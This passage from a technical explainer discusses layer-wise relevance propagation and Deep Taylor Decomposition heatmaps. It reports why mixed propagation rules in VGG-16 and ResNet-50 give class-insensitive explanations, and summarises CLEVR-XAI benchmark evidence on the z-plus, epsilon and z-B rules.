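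Sixt and colleagues tested this combination and found only a partial improvement. In VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the heatmaps, but mainly by making whole areas stronger or weaker. The z rule at the top determines how much relevance each position in the last convolutional layer receives. Below that layer, the alpha-beta rule converges as before, so the details within each area hardly depend on the class. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, choosing a different class changes the brightness of 64 areas in a largely fixed heatmap.

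In ResNet-50, the mixture did not solve the problem even at this coarse scale. The network averages over all positions before its final layer, so the z rule passes the same gradient to every position. Its last convolutions also work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, so a few layers are enough to mix relevance across the whole image.

Gu and colleagues proposed another remedy, which subtracts a heatmap for all the other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. In the two-neuron example, subtracting class B's heatmap from class A's after three layers gives (0.008, −0.008). The signs are right, and rescaling makes the difference visible, but each further layer shrinks it to a fifth of its size until rounding errors dominate.

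Arras and colleagues found that mixing propagation rules did not improve scores on CLEVR-XAI. Using the epsilon rule in the last three layers gave scores equal to or slightly worse than those from using z-plus in all the hidden layers. Scores were consistently worse with epsilon in all the fully connected layers, and very poor with epsilon in every layer. However, the benchmark does not test for the main advantage of a mixture, which is that its heatmaps depend on the answer.

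### Evidence about the derivation

A high benchmark score for the z-plus rule is weak evidence for DTD, because it supports two other methods equally. LRP already contained the rule, and Excitation Backprop, which has a separate origin, is equivalent to it.

The z-plus heatmaps in the class-insensitivity tests could meet the theory's consistency requirements, being non-negative and accounting for the whole output apart from any share assigned to biases, and still be nearly the same for a cat and a dog. Consistency therefore does not guarantee a useful explanation, even when a root point justifies each step. The result is not evidence against Taylor expansions in general, since the z rule also has a root point and does not converge.

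CLEVR-XAI also includes a small test of a rule from the derivation. Arras and colleagues tried the z-B, w-squared and flat rules for the pixels, and z-B worked best. It also beat z-plus, although both rules suit pixel values from 0 to 1, which are non-negative. This suggests that the derivation produced a useful formula, but the input domain alone was not enough to predict which of the two would work better.

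A more direct test would apply the same rules to a network that meets the theory's assumptions and one that doesn't. Arras and colleagues trained their relation network without constraints on its biases. They propose training another with negative biases and positive outputs, as DTD requires, to see whether its heatmaps are more accurate.
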